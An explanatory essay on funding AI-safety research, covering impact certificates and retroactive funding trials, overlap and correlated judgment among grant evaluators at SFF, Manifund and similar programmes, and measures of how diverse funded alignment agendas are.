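Regrantors, fund managers and S-process evaluators judge a project before the work is done. A retroactive funder judges the results instead, so a researcher with an unpopular idea only has to convince a sceptical funder that it worked. But somebody still has to pay for the research in the meantime, and that person has to predict both the result and the later funder's opinion of it.

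### Where the idea came from

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested that anyone who does something good could issue and sell a certificate of impact for it. Issuing one can be as simple as stating in a blog post who owns the credit. Christiano and Grace then announced the Impact Purchase in *$10k of experimental EA funding*. They planned to spend $10,000 in 2015 on certificates for work that people had already finished.

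*Impact purchase first round results* (The Impact Purchase, 2015) lists eight submissions, including research, translation, teaching and party planning. The buyers had to evaluate them quickly and apologised for any inaccuracies. *Rounds 1* (Christiano and Grace, 2015) describes five rounds of purchases and a pricing method based on how much each project had increased donations. This method suits outreach better than theoretical research. The buyers had spent half the money when they announced a simplified last round in *Final round of the impact purchase* (2015).

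The Impact Purchase rewarded finished work but didn't pay for anyone to start. Christiano and Grace (2015) acknowledge in *Projections vs. Evaluations* that many projects can't begin unless a large funder predicts they will succeed. They suggest that small projects could grow step by step, or that interested philanthropists could provide the early money.

In 2021 Optimism, a company that makes transactions on the Ethereum blockchain cheaper, proposed a larger version with Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum. Buterin argued that people agree more easily about what has been useful than about what will be, so a "Results Oracle" would use Optimism's profits from running its network to pay projects that had proved valuable. Matuschak, in *Retroactive public goods funding*, notes that the proposal left the method of payment open. Experts could divide the money, or the oracle could reward holders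 of a tradable token for each project, which would let early backers share the proceeds.

### From certificate to payout

An impact certificate brings in an investor who pays for the work beforehand. OPTIC, a student forecasting tournament, went through the whole process in a 2023 trial that Manifund and Scott Alexander ran. *Impact Market Mini-Grants Results*, on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports the trial's results.

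1. OPTIC's founders issued a certificate that entitled its owners to any later reward. One founder, Saul Munn, kept 22% of it.
2. Three investors bought the rest, at a price that valued the whole project at about $5,000.
3. The founders ran a pilot tournament with 31 competitors.
4. Five judges assessed the results, and the later funders settled on a value of $9,200.
5. The funders bought the certificate from its owners. Munn received $2,024, and the largest investor turned $3,306 into $6,072.

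An investor who doesn't want to wait for the judgement can sell to someone else, if anyone will buy.

### When an investor would buy

Suppose a project costs $20,000 and has a 10% chance of a result that a later funder would value at $400,000, but otherwise achieves nothing. If the funder pays full value for a success, the certificate is worth $40,000 on average, so an investor who buys all of it for $20,000 doubles their money on average. If investors compete for it, the researcher might sell half for $20,000 and keep the other half.

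The table adds three complications one at a time. First, the investor has to wait two years and wants a return of 20% a year. Second, there is only a 50% chance that the later funder will still exist and be willing to pay. Third, the funder caps payouts at $100,000.

| Complications | Value of the certificate today | Chance of success needed to break even |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $40,000 | 5% |
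| Two-year wait | $27,800 | 7.2% |
| Wait and uncertain funder | $13,900 | 14.4% |
| Wait, uncertain funder and cap | $3,500 | 57.6% |

The investor would accept the wait on its own, but not with uncertainty about the funder added. To make up for both, the funder would have to promise $576,000 for a result it values at $400,000.

The cap lowers the value of long shots most. A safer project with an 80% chance of a $50,000 result is also worth $13,900 after discounting for the wait and the uncertain funder. The cap doesn't change that value, but it cuts the long shot's value by three quarters.

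Even without a formal cap, a funder may be unwilling to pay enough. Alexander wrote after the 2023 trial that he wouldn't want to pay investors much more than they had put in, because he would feel ripped off. But someone who invests in projects with a 10% chance of success must receive ten times the cost of each successful project to break even.

### Can an investor profit from a minority view?

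Suppose every foundation thinks the project has only a 2% chance of success. The project looks worth $8,000 to them, so none of them will spend $20,000 on it. An investor who believes the chance is 10% can buy the certificate without persuading any of them. If the investor is right, such purchases make an average profit of $20,000 each, before the complications. A foundation that promises to pay for success risks little by its own estimate, because it expects to pay only $8,000 on average.

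Impact Markets, a team that built an early certificate marketplace, argued that investors could come from many more backgrounds and networks than existing grant evaluators. The later funder would also have fewer projects to examine, only a tenth as many if just 10% succeed.

The investor needs enough money to absorb losses, though. Someone who buys ten such certificates for a total of $200,000 still faces a 35% chance that none will succeed.

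A larger problem is that the later judges may have the same taste as the funders who refused the project. Years after a researcher publishes a theory of how to align AI, experts may still disagree about whether it matters. If the later funder recognises only one in four successes, the certificate's value falls from $40,000 to $10,000, even before investors discount it for the wait. Investors then do better by predicting the judges' opinions than by finding good research that the judges would dislike. Impact Markets itself expected very few investors to put significant money into anything that major funders hadn't clearly said they wanted.

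Failures are also hard to price. Suppose a clear negative result would save other researchers $15,000 of wasted work. The 90% chance of that saving raises the project's average value to $53,500, but the certificate is still worth only $40,000 if the funder pays just for positive results. A funder could pay for negative results too, but would have to judge whether a project failed because the idea was bad or because the test was badly run.

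Finally, researchers without savings can't afford to wait for a reward. Investors can provide money upfront if a project attracts any, but poor researchers may have to sell most of their future reward to get started. In the 2023 trial, the founder of a course at the University of Maryland sold his whole certificate to an investor for $300. Alexander and Manifund later paid $7,500 for it, all of which went to the investor.

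### The Astral Codex Ten and Manifund rounds

The 2023 trial covered forecasting rather than AI safety. Investors put $33,220 into 18 projects. The judges valued the results at $21,125, and only the Maryland course made money for its investor. Alexander and Manifund's founder then raised their offers for two other projects they liked. That made three projects profitable and brought the total to about $31,000, so investors as a group still lost money.

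The judges also disagreed with many of the investors' choices. The best-funded project, which got $8,000, subsidised prediction markets that the judges thought would have added little to existing ones. Nobody invested in the *Base Rate Times*, a website that presents forecasts like a newspaper. Its creator built it with his own money, and the judges thought it was worth $6,000. He had valued it at $20,000, so investors who paid that price would have lost money. An ordinary funder could have covered his costs.

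One project in the trial, Devansh Mehta's effort to build an impact market for investigative journalism in India, was close to a pure contrarian bet. Marcus Abramovitch, a judge who later reviewed applications for grantmaking.ai, recommended paying $50,000, more than twice what the other judges assigned to all 18 projects combined. The funders used the median of the five judges' figures, which was $1,000. An average would have given Mehta at least $10,000, even if the other four judges had recommended nothing.

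Alexander thought the trial had failed Mehta, because the project wasn't finished and the judges still had to guess about its future. He offered to let Mehta and his main investor give up the $1,000 and return later, when the certificate could be worth between $0 and $10,000. The offer gave the project more time, but the cap was only a fifth of its one supporter's estimate.

Manifund then tried certificates for other purposes, such as inviting entrants in Open Philanthropy's $225,000 AI essay contest to sell shares in their possible winnings. Entrants offered shares in only five essays, and none of those won. Manifund concluded that finding a later funder was the hardest part, since most donors are used to paying before the work is done. Certificates received $45,000 through its site in 2023, compared with $2.01 million for grants.

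From November 2023 to February 2024, Manifund paid $16,000 to 12 projects for the community around Manifold, a prediction market site. Manifund offered to buy certificates every month, but nobody sold until the last round, because each offer covered only the work done so far. It also added an automated trader that would always buy or sell. Prices stayed too high, perhaps because people who thought a project was overvalued had no way to bet against it.

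The 2024 round was a better test of whether investors would pay for projects that a conventional judge had passed over, because it was open only to applicants who had not received a direct Astral Codex Ten grant. Investors funded 12 of more than 50 proposals with about $50,000 in total. About $17,000 of that came from 24 volunteers investing a donor's money, most with budgets of $500 each. Any winnings would go to charity, so investors could earn more money to give away but could not keep it.

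According to Manifund, five funders promised to judge the results a year later, including the next Astral Codex Ten Grants, SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund. Several buyers give an unusual project more chances, but these were mostly established funders from the same community. The Long-Term Future Fund has since closed, so the 50% chance in the worked example is plausible for research that takes more than a couple of years.

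Before those funders had decided, Manifund reported that it still hadn't found a case where certificates led to better funding decisions. Investor interest was disappointing, and both founders and investors found the rules confusing.

### Optimism's rounds

Optimism ran its first round in late 2021 and divided $1 million among 58 of 76 nominated projects. Optimism's *RetroPGF Round 1* reports 24 voters, called badgeholders, and Buterin's *Review of Optimism retro funding round 1* (2021) counts 22 participants in the vote. The round rewarded past work, so it tested retroactive judging but not whether investors would pay for work in advance.

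The voters used quadratic voting, in which the number of credits a person spends on a project is the square of the number of votes they give it. One person who spends 100 credits on a project gives it ten votes, while 22 people who spend one credit each give it 22. The method lets people express strong support, but the same number of credits produces more votes when more people share the spending.

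The rewards were fairly even. The median project received $14,670, and about 2.5 times that was enough to reach the top tenth. An investor who backs long shots needs a much larger gap between ordinary and outstanding successes.

In the second round, 69 of 71 badgeholders voted on how to divide 10 million OP tokens, according to Optimism's *RetroPGF2*. This round had more voters, but that doesn't necessarily help a project with one knowledgeable supporter.

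*A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* recommends replacing the voting method with a "moving phantoms" rule. The rule takes a kind of median of the voters' proposals for each project, adding artificial votes that shift until the grants match the budget. This keeps the outcome close to what voters want overall and gives nobody a reason to exaggerate. But like the median in Alexander's trial, it would usually give little weight to one voter who sincerely thinks a project is worth far more than the others do.

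### The Corrigibility Research Fund

Retroactive funding for alignment research itself is very recent. In 2026 Peter McCluskey, a longtime donor to alignment research, paid for the Corrigibility Research Fund, which Max Harms of MIRI runs as a volunteer. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, Harms (2026) announced $48,000 in prizes in September, after giving out $27,000 in July. The money went to about two dozen researchers, who received roughly $3,000 on average. Rubi Hudson received $14,000 for a method of constructing goals that let an AI system accept changes to them.

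These prizes can't have caused much of the work they rewarded, since the fund was new. Hudson's paper, for example, had appeared in October 2025. Retroactive funding changes what people work on only if they expect it to continue, and Harms hopes to make the prizes regular, predictable and large. He planned to award more than $60,000 in December 2026.

The fund combines prizes with conventional grants, which help researchers who can't afford to wait for a prize. Its first grant round gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants, according to Manifund. Harms would also like investors to support researchers in return for a share of later prizes, but the July and September awards were ordinary payments to researchers.

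Harms started from a minority view, that the field spends too little on alignment itself and especially on corrigibility. He also passed over famous researchers such as Christiano in favour of less established people. But he alone decides which work deserves a prize, and he prefers work that influences real systems. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) warns that very esoteric theory and methods incompatible with current machine learning are unlikely to get funding. A researcher with a contrarian view of corrigibility may therefore still struggle, although Harms welcomes arguments against his own account of it.

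### Investors don't pay for harm

*Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (Ofer and Cotton-Barratt, 2022) objects that investors profit when a risky project turns out well but lose no more when it does harm than when it simply fails. Suppose the $20,000 project also has a 10% chance of causing $1 million of damage. On average it does $60,000 more harm than good, even before counting its costs. The certificate is still worth $40,000, because its price can't fall below zero.

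In the unilateralist's curse, one over-optimistic funder is enough to start a harmful project. When funders pay for results afterwards, an investor might back a project even while agreeing with everyone else that it will probably do more harm than good.

In a reply to *Being an individual alignment grantmaker*, a reader who had their own ideas for impact markets expected current designs to make the alignment problem worse overall. General AI progress produces knowledge and software that many people can use, so a market that rewards public benefits would tend to reward that progress too.

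One remedy is for later funders to pay no more than a project seemed to be worth before it started. The example project would then earn nothing even if it succeeded, and investors who expected this wouldn't buy. But Ofer and Cotton-Barratt doubt that funders would follow the rule. A risk that turned out well looks more sensible in hindsight, and one careless funder with enough money can keep the price high.

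Readers of their essay suggested other fixes:

- Investors could put down collateral, which they would lose if the project did harm. In the example, the collateral would have to exceed $200,000 to wipe out the average profit. Few small investors could afford that, even for good projects.
- Investors could buy insurance against the harm. A fair premium would be about $100,000, which would stop the example project. Someone would still have to estimate the risk beforehand and judge the damage afterwards.
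- Sceptics could bet against the certificate. This wouldn't work here, because the certificate really is worth $40,000 to its owner however much harm the project might do. Anyone who bet on a lower price would lose money on average.

Impact Markets replied that prize contests have the same flaw and don't routinely cause catastrophes. It also promised to remove dangerous certificates, limit resale and cap values if risks appeared. Those controls could prevent some harm, but they give a central operator a veto. A cap would also first drive away investors who back long shots.

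Ofer and Cotton-Barratt also worry that people who build impact markets could later sell certificates for having built them, so they want funders to pay for such work only in advance. They still think impact markets could have very high potential if someone found a reliable way to avoid these risks.

### Would an ordinary prize do as well?

Without investors, retroactive funding is close to an ordinary prize. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Markets* describes this version as easy to run but of little help to projects that need money to begin. It may mostly encourage cheap work that people might have done anyway. In Manifund's Manifold round, the best projects had received no money from investors, which supports using prizes for that kind of work.

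Prizes also make researchers bear the risk, because those who enter a contest and don't win receive nothing for their time. That may be acceptable for an essay, but few people could spend a year on a research agenda without knowing whether they would be paid.

A prize works best when the funder can describe success in advance. SFF has announced a prize of $5–20 million for starting a system in which AI companies inspect one another's security under independent supervision. It will also consider grants for planned inspections, so a team needn't pay for everything itself. A contrarian agenda is harder to reward with a prize, because the funder may not know what result to ask for.

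Investors can also share the risk without impact certificates. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Unusual funding models* describes social impact bonds, in which investors pay for a service and a donor or government repays them with a premium if the service achieves enough. *What happened to impact markets* proposes that organisations become ordinary companies. Small funders such as AISTOF would buy shares, and large ones such as Coefficient Giving would later pay the companies prizes for good work. This needs no new kind of asset, but it suits a team building a product better than a theorist who needs six months' salary.

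## How independent are the judges?

Twelve evaluators give a project twelve separate chances at funding only if they don't share blind spots. Evaluators who trained in the same places, trust the same referees or read one another's comments before judging tend to make the same mistakes, so each extra opinion adds less than the one before.

Suppose *n* judges each estimate a project's value with some error. All the errors have variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The variance of the judges' average is then (σ²/*n*)(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), while for *m* independent judges it would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

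*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

| Judges | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 12 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 40 | 8.2 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

Twelve judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two independent ones. Adding more judges can't raise the effective number above 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so the limit here is two. Five judges with a correlation of 0.1 are worth 3.6 independent ones, which is more than 40 judges with a correlation of 0.3 are worth.

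This formula applies when a funder averages opinions. Correlation has a different effect when one judge's approval is enough to fund a project. In the earlier example, five judges each approve a good contrarian project 30% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time. Suppose that all five share the same verdict half the time and otherwise decide independently, which makes the correlation between any two verdicts 0.5. The good project's chance of funding falls from 83% to 57%, and the bad one's falls from 41% to 25%. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise the good project's chance above 65%. Correlated judges miss more good projects, but they also make the unilateralist's curse milder, because one judge is less likely to be wildly optimistic when the others are not.

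Under this rule, a single independent judge can greatly improve a good project's chance of funding. If eleven judges always agree and a twelfth decides independently, the effective number of judges is only 1.2, but the project gets two chances instead of one, and its chance of funding rises from 30% to 51%. For contrarian research, the average correlation between judges matters less than whether any judge with a budget evaluates projects differently from the rest.

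### Who judges for more than one funder

Calculating ρ would require individual evaluators' scores. Public lists of judges provide a rougher indication of how much the programmes overlap. The table counts:

- the evaluators SFF named for 2024 and 2025, plus Zach Stein-Perlman for 2026
- the eight evaluators Habryka named for *Lightcone Commons*, one of whom will join in a later round
- the first ten regrantors of 2025 and two earlier ones, Hubinger and Kidd, all named in Manifund's announcement
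- the five Long-Term Future Fund managers whom Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, in *July 2021*, list as the report's authors, plus Caleb Parikh, who later ran the fund.

| Programme | Named judges | Also on another programme's list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 13 | Mowshowitz, Soares |
| Lightcone Commons | 8 | Mowshowitz, Soares, Habryka, Parikh |
| Manifund regranting | 12 | Hubinger |
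| Long-Term Future Fund | 6 | Habryka, Parikh, Hubinger |
| All four | 34 different people | 5 |

Five of the 34 people appear on more than one list, and none of the ten new regrantors does. The true overlap is probably larger. Half of SFF's evaluators in 2024 and a quarter in 2025 chose to remain anonymous, and the table leaves out SFF's 40 or so speculators and its earlier rounds. Habryka, for example, was also an SFF evaluator in 2021. He has listed ten more people he would like to recruit to Lightcone Commons. None had agreed when he listed them, and three are already in the table.

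There is more overlap between judges and grantees. Of the 18 people on Habryka's list and Manifund's list of new regrantors, nine founded, lead or work for an organisation that SFF recommended for funding in 2024 or 2025. Five are on Lightcone Commons: Soares and Yudkowsky (MIRI), Habryka (Lightcone Infrastructure), Parikh (the AI Risk Mitigation Fund) and Mowshowitz (Balsa, a policy nonprofit). The other four are regrantors: O'Gara (Longview), Hobbhahn (Apollo Research), Larsen (AI Futures Project) and Joel Becker (METR, which tests what AI models can do).

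Manifund also says that many of its 2025 regrantors began as its grantees, and gives Hobbhahn, Tamay Besiroglu and Lisa Thiergart as examples. Counting Besiroglu and Thiergart, at least six of the ten had either received a regrant or worked for an SFF grantee. Manifund considers this a strength, and compares regranting to the way successful startup founders become investors and help choose the next generation of startups.

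The programmes fund one another too. In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund received $675,000 from Tallinn through SFF. In 2024 SFF's Main Track recommended $530,000 for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, $522,000 for Longview and $90,000 for Manifund. One panel's opinion can therefore affect how much money another panel has.

This makes the judges' errors less likely to be independent, but it doesn't show that anyone favoured a colleague. AI safety is a small field, and most people who know enough to judge its research are employed by organisations that need donations.

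### Why judges make the same mistakes

One reason judges' views overlap is that they have read the same things and learned to reason in the same way. Mowshowitz described this after SFF's second round of 2021. He doesn't consider himself an effective altruist, and only one of the other five evaluators shared many of his doubts about the movement. The rest mostly reasoned in its terms, whether or not they identified with it. In his account, organisations with a credible effective altruist label got the benefit of the doubt, and plans that resembled familiar ways of doing good had an advantage. He wasn't accusing the other evaluators of favouritism.

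Judges may also rely on the same references. Evaluators in 2021 didn't have time to investigate most applicants, so they relied on existing impressions and on people they trusted. If two evaluators ask the same researcher about an applicant, their opinions are based on the same piece of evidence. A vague remark that a group might not be competent could harm that group considerably.

For example, some evaluators had heard general doubts about the honesty and rigour of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after a nuclear war. The specific complaint they identified was that ALLFED had misestimated the yearly risk of nuclear war and had not fixed the error when someone pointed it out. Mowshowitz made his own estimate of the group's impact and still wanted to fund it, and others who checked reached the same conclusion. ALLFED received a grant,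 though Mowshowitz thinks the concern lowered the amount it could expect. It corrected its estimate after its director spent several hours on the phone with him. Independent checking limited the damage in this case, but evaluators can check only a few applicants this way.

The problem persisted in later rounds. In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) says he was most confident when he could verify an achievement himself or when someone he trusted was involved in a project or vouched for it. He read most applications once, and even the ones he investigated closely usually got at most a 30- to 60-minute call. He had no doubt that this favoured insiders and suspected that he hadn't corrected for it enough. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) wrote that in the 2025 round he had again worked well beyond the required hours and still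 had to rely heavily on rules of thumb.

Public endorsements can make judges agree even when they would have reached different conclusions alone. Suppose a project is equally likely to be good or bad, and each regrantor's own impression is right 70% of the time. The first two like it and fund it, and the second would have declined after a bad impression, even knowing that the first had funded it. A third has a bad impression but, given the first two grants, should still think the project has a 70% chance of being good. The third therefore funds it too, as does everyone who comes later. After five grants, only the first two reflect independent opinions. A donor who treated all five as independent would think the project had a 99% chance of being good, when the actual chance is 84%.

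Something similar may have happened with Timaeus, since Manifund believes early public comments from Hubinger and Kidd probably helped Timaeus raise more from SFF. Cascades like this harm exploration less under a one-yes rule than on a committee, because the first funder must decide without an endorsement to follow. They mainly affect how much money a project attracts afterwards. They can also make support look broader than it is, since refusals are rarely public. Mowshowitz, for example, leaves organisations he thinks would be poor choices off his list of nonprofits without naming them.

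Zollman's simulated networks of scientists are only a limited guide to regranting, because his scientists share experimental results, while a regrantor who copies an endorsement may add no new evidence.

Finally, a few people select most of the judges. In 2021 Tallinn chose the candidates for SFF's panel, then picked the final group using several criteria and some randomness. He wanted a range of perspectives and a mix of new and returning evaluators, which should lower the correlation between judges. But he could choose only from people he had thought of or heard about, and Habryka and Manifund face the same limit when they choose judges. Mowshowitz noted that an evaluator who strayed too far from the spirit of the process could lose influence over the money and might not be invited back.

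### What shared context is worth

Judges who know the field make correlated mistakes, but they may also make smaller ones. Suppose six insiders have errors with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The variance of their average is 0.58. Replacing all six with independent outsiders whose typical error is twice as large would raise it to 0.67. Replacing only one could lower it to 0.52, if the funder gave the outsider about 13% of the weight.

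Inside knowledge is most useful for projects that look unimpressive on paper. Mowshowitz advises donors to give where they have local knowledge, especially if other people would find the work hard to understand. Large funders probably already support the obvious opportunities. If a donor knows that other funders passed over a researcher only because they hadn't heard of that person, the donor has less reason to worry that those funders saw a problem the donor missed.

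People from the same network also disagree, sometimes sharply. In 2021, every SFF evaluator would have returned a substantial part of the money if allocating it alone, but together they found enough projects to spend almost all of it. Mowshowitz objected so strongly to funding the AI Objectives Institute that he would have vetoed SFF's endorsement of the grant, but the evaluators had unanimously given up their veto power, and the project received the money.

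The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) now lets evaluators publicly disendorse a recommendation without stopping it. In its 2025 round, at least two evaluators disendorsed the $667,000 recommendation for Ovelle Bio, and at least one disendorsed the $30,000 recommendation for Zig Zag Technology. Stein-Perlman attributes some of his dissatisfaction with SFF's grants to disagreements with its other evaluators and funders.

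However, different grants don't always mean different opinions. In both 2024 and 2025, Mowshowitz gave low priority to programmes that recruit and train new researchers, partly because he expected other evaluators to fund them. In 2024 he also avoided spending much of his budget on METR, which he admired, because it could raise money elsewhere. Two evaluators with the same views might divide up the work like this and produce very different lists. Evaluators who disagree can also end up making similar grants. In 2021, social pressure and a spirit of cooperation helped block all funding for several organisations that evaluators initially wanted to fund, after colleagues argued that they would do harm.

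### Conflicts of interest

The funders address personal conflicts of interest more directly than correlated opinions. In SFF's 2021 round, evaluators declared their conflicts and the group voted on each one. A conflicted evaluator could answer questions about the organisation but couldn't otherwise discuss it or direct money to it. Mowshowitz had to stay out of the decision on Lightcone, and he believes this cost Lightcone a significant amount of money. Recusal can therefore remove an applicant's best-informed supporter, although under the S-process any other evaluator can still fund that applicant.

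In 2024 SFF recommended $33,000 from the Freedom Track for Balsa, which Mowshowitz runs, while he was one of the track's three evaluators. If the 2021 rule still applied, the other two evaluators must have directed all of it. Readers can see the connection because his role and the track's grants are public. If an evaluator were anonymous, readers would have to trust SFF's internal checks.

Disclosure is also common outside formal rounds. Mowshowitz names Lightcone Infrastructure as his top choice for donors, but first explains that he has long-standing relationships with its staff and sits on the board of its former parent organisation. Donors still can't tell how far to discount his opinion. Disclosure and recusal also don't remove the correlation between judges' opinions, because the remaining judges may know the same people and have heard the same things about them.

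### Attempts to make judges more independent

SFF introduced its specialised tracks in 2024, partly because of concern that its usual process neglected questions of freedom. The tracks also separated the evaluators. Mowshowitz could discuss applications with only two others, which protected the three of them from the larger group's influence but made it harder to divide up well over 100 applications. He regarded the isolation as a problem, but it may have been one of the tracks' main benefits for a funder trying to avoid shared mistakes.

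The Fairness Track provides the clearest evidence that different evaluators find different projects. SFF's 2024 list shows no speculation grant for nine of the organisations it recommended, so evaluators apparently chose to consider them although no speculator had backed them. Eight of the nine, including research groups at Brown, Berkeley and the University of Rhode Island, together received $1.87 million of the Fairness Track's $2.26 million. The Main and Freedom Tracks gave nothing to any of the nine.

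This pattern disappeared in 2025, when only $5,000 of the Fairness Track's $1.8 million went to an organisation without a speculation grant. Speculators may have begun supporting such groups, or the evaluators may have stopped looking beyond the approved applications. Either way, specialised panels add less independence if the same speculators decide which applications the panels see. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, all three tracks evaluate the same guaranteed applications.

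The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has also looked for evaluators it doesn't know. Before the 2026 round, it publicly asked for candidates for its specialised tracks and themed rounds, and for networks where it might find them. It posted one request on LessWrong, the forum Lightcone Infrastructure runs, but many readers there already belong to the network SFF was trying to reach beyond. Lightcone Commons lets funders bring their own evaluators, who can recommend organisations that never applied. Evaluators chosen this way could add more independence than a public call, provided the funders know different people.

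Mowshowitz's experience as an evaluator in 2021 suggests what a different outlook can add. A colleague told him he always raised concerns nobody else would have anticipated. He also brought in an applicant from outside the usual circle, the Indian branch of economist Tyler Cowen's grant programme Emergent Ventures. He felt he mostly failed to persuade the other evaluators of his central criticisms, but under the S-process he could still direct money without persuading them.

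Rotating the membership is easier. None of the four people SFF named on its 2025 Main Track was among the three it named in 2024. The specialised tracks changed less. Mowshowitz and Nell Watson returned to the Freedom Track, and Irene Solaiman returned to the Fairness Track. According to Stein-Perlman, most evaluators in 2026 were doing the job for the first time. Rotation prevents one person's blind spot from becoming permanent, but it does little if the replacements share it.

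The most direct way to deal with cascades would be to have each judge record a score before seeing anyone else's and before any discussion. The Long-Term Future Fund's early reviews came close to this, while reviewers at grantmaking.ai could see one another's scores. Hiding scores would stop judges from copying one another, but they could still rely on the same reputations.

SFF may already have the data to test how much discussion narrows disagreement. Its evaluators produce initial and final versions of their curves, and each may publish their own. If the final curves were much more alike than the initial ones, discussion would be making their judgments more correlated, though the evaluators might also be correcting real mistakes. In 2023, SFF and Lightspeed Grants ran their processes concurrently with different evaluators. Comparing how the two panels treated the same applicants would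 show how often one panel funds something the other rejects, though this would be an imperfect test of independence because Tallinn was the main funder of both.

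## Do these funders back a wider range of alignment research?

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of AI safety funders by research agenda, so this answer relies on grant lists and partial surveys. These suggest that pluralistic funders funded some unusual alignment research early. But much of the variety in their grants lies outside alignment research, and central funders also support many agendas.

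### Measuring diversity

Suppose two funders each spend $1 million on technical research. Funder A divides its money among three agendas:

- 50% for sparse coding, which breaks down a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts
- 30% for AI control
- 20% for agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents are and how they make decisions.

Funder B gives 25% each to sparse coding, reverse engineering of neural networks, lie detectors for AI models, and activation engineering, which steers a model by changing its internal activity.

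The simplest measure is the number of categories, which is three for A and four for B. This count doesn't reflect how evenly the money is spread, so a category containing only a $1,000 travel grant counts as much as one containing a research institute.

Shannon entropy takes the shares into account. If *p*ᵢ is the share of money in category *i*, the entropy is −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ. For A this is 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03, and for B it is 1.39. The Simpson index, 1 − Σ *p*ᵢ², is the chance that two dollars picked at random went to different categories. For A it is 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62, and for B it is 0.75. Small categories affect the entropy more than they affect the Simpson index.

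Unlike these measures, Rao–Stirling diversity accounts for how different the categories are. Each pair of categories has a distance *d*ᵢⱼ between 0 (the same) and 1 (completely different), and the measure is the sum of *d*ᵢⱼ*p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ over all pairs of different categories, counting each pair in both orders. This is the average distance between the categories of two randomly chosen dollars, and it equals the Simpson index if every distance is 1.

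Suppose B's four agendas are all 0.2 apart, while A's sparse coding and control are 0.6 apart and its agent foundations is 0.9 from both. A's diversity is then 2 × (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.47. B's is 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15.

| Measure | Funder A | Funder B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of categories | 3 | 4 |
| Shannon entropy | 1.03 | 1.39 |
| Simpson index | 0.62 | 0.75 |
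| Rao–Stirling diversity | 0.47 | 0.15 |

B is more diverse on the first three measures, and A on the last. Rao–Stirling is closest to what supporters of pluralistic funding mean by a wide range, but somebody has to choose the distances between research areas. An analyst could estimate them from how often papers in two areas cite the same work, though that would be difficult for a new agenda with very few papers.

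Changing the taxonomy can also reverse the comparison. All four of B's agendas are kinds of interpretability, so in a broader taxonomy B has one category and a Simpson index of zero, while A still has three categories.

Counting grants instead of dollars can reverse the ranking again. Suppose A made three grants in each of its categories, while B made nine small grants for lie detectors and one large grant in each of its other categories. The Simpson index by number of grants is then 0.67 for A and 0.42 for B. Grant counts better show how many ideas a funder has tried, while dollars better show which ideas got enough money to become serious programmes.

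### Maps of alignment research

The most detailed recent classification is *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, by the research group Arb Research. It covers about a year of work, and its authors spent roughly two hours on each entry. Its website lists 74 agendas apart from the AI companies' own safety programmes, and names funders for many of them.

Coefficient Giving, under its new or old name, appears as a funder of at least 25 agendas. SFF, Manifund, EA Funds or the Long-Term Future Fund appears for at least 12, and at least seven of those also name Coefficient. For four agendas, the review names one of the smaller funders but not Coefficient:

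- developmental interpretability
- the supervision of AI systems that improve other AI systems
- aligning AI to the social role it plays
- theory for aligning several AI systems at once.

This is some evidence that the smaller funders fund different research, but the lists are incomplete. For example, the entry for agent foundations lists no funder, although SFF has funded several people in the area. According to the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology*, the reviewers don't collate public funding figures, so the lists don't show how much each funder gave or when it started.

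The review also relies on papers and blog posts. It aims to include early, hard-to-explain work but says it mostly fails to, so it probably misses some of the projects for which a small grant from one enthusiastic judge would matter most. It also contains ordinary errors. For example, a commenter found that the entry on one company's research listed papers under titles that don't exist. Coefficient paid for the review, which is relevant when using it to compare Coefficient with other funders, though it isn't a reason to distrust the classification.

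The categories used to classify the research change between years. In 2024 the main division was between controlling AI systems and understanding them. In 2025 it was between "black-box" methods, which study a model's behaviour, and "white-box" methods, which study its internals. A funder's measured diversity could therefore change even if its grants stayed the same.

*Orthodox Problems* (2025), from Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, sorts the same agendas by the problem they address. It links 24 agendas to the difficulty of specifying human values and only six to the difficulty of making AI systems accept correction. A funder that supported all 24 would look very diverse by method but quite narrow by problem. Other researchers divide the field differently. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt* (2025), by a postdoctoral researcher, warns that its taxonomy is probably biased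 towards familiar areas.

A fair comparison would also have to adjust for the number of grants, since a funder that makes more grants will reach more agendas by chance. If each grant went to one of the 74 agendas at random, the 88 grants SFF recommended in 2025 would reach about 52 of them, and Coefficient's 232 grants would reach about 71.

### What divided SFF's evaluators in 2025

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round is the best public evidence on how judges differ. Of its 88 grants, 33 drew on only one track (19 on Freedom, 11 on Main and three on Fairness), and nine drew on all three. The 33 single-track grants were 37.5% of the grants but received only 16% of the money, $5.47 million of $34.33 million. Three of them also received money from the synthetic evaluator that averages the other evaluators' curves, so 30 had a single source.

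This count excludes any grant that got even a token amount from a second track, so it leaves out the most striking differences. If we instead count every grant that got at least 90% of its money from one track, there are 46, worth about $14.5 million, or 42% of the round.

| Recipient | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 |
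| ACS Research, which studies systems of many interacting agents | $17,000 | $689,000 | $0 | $0 |
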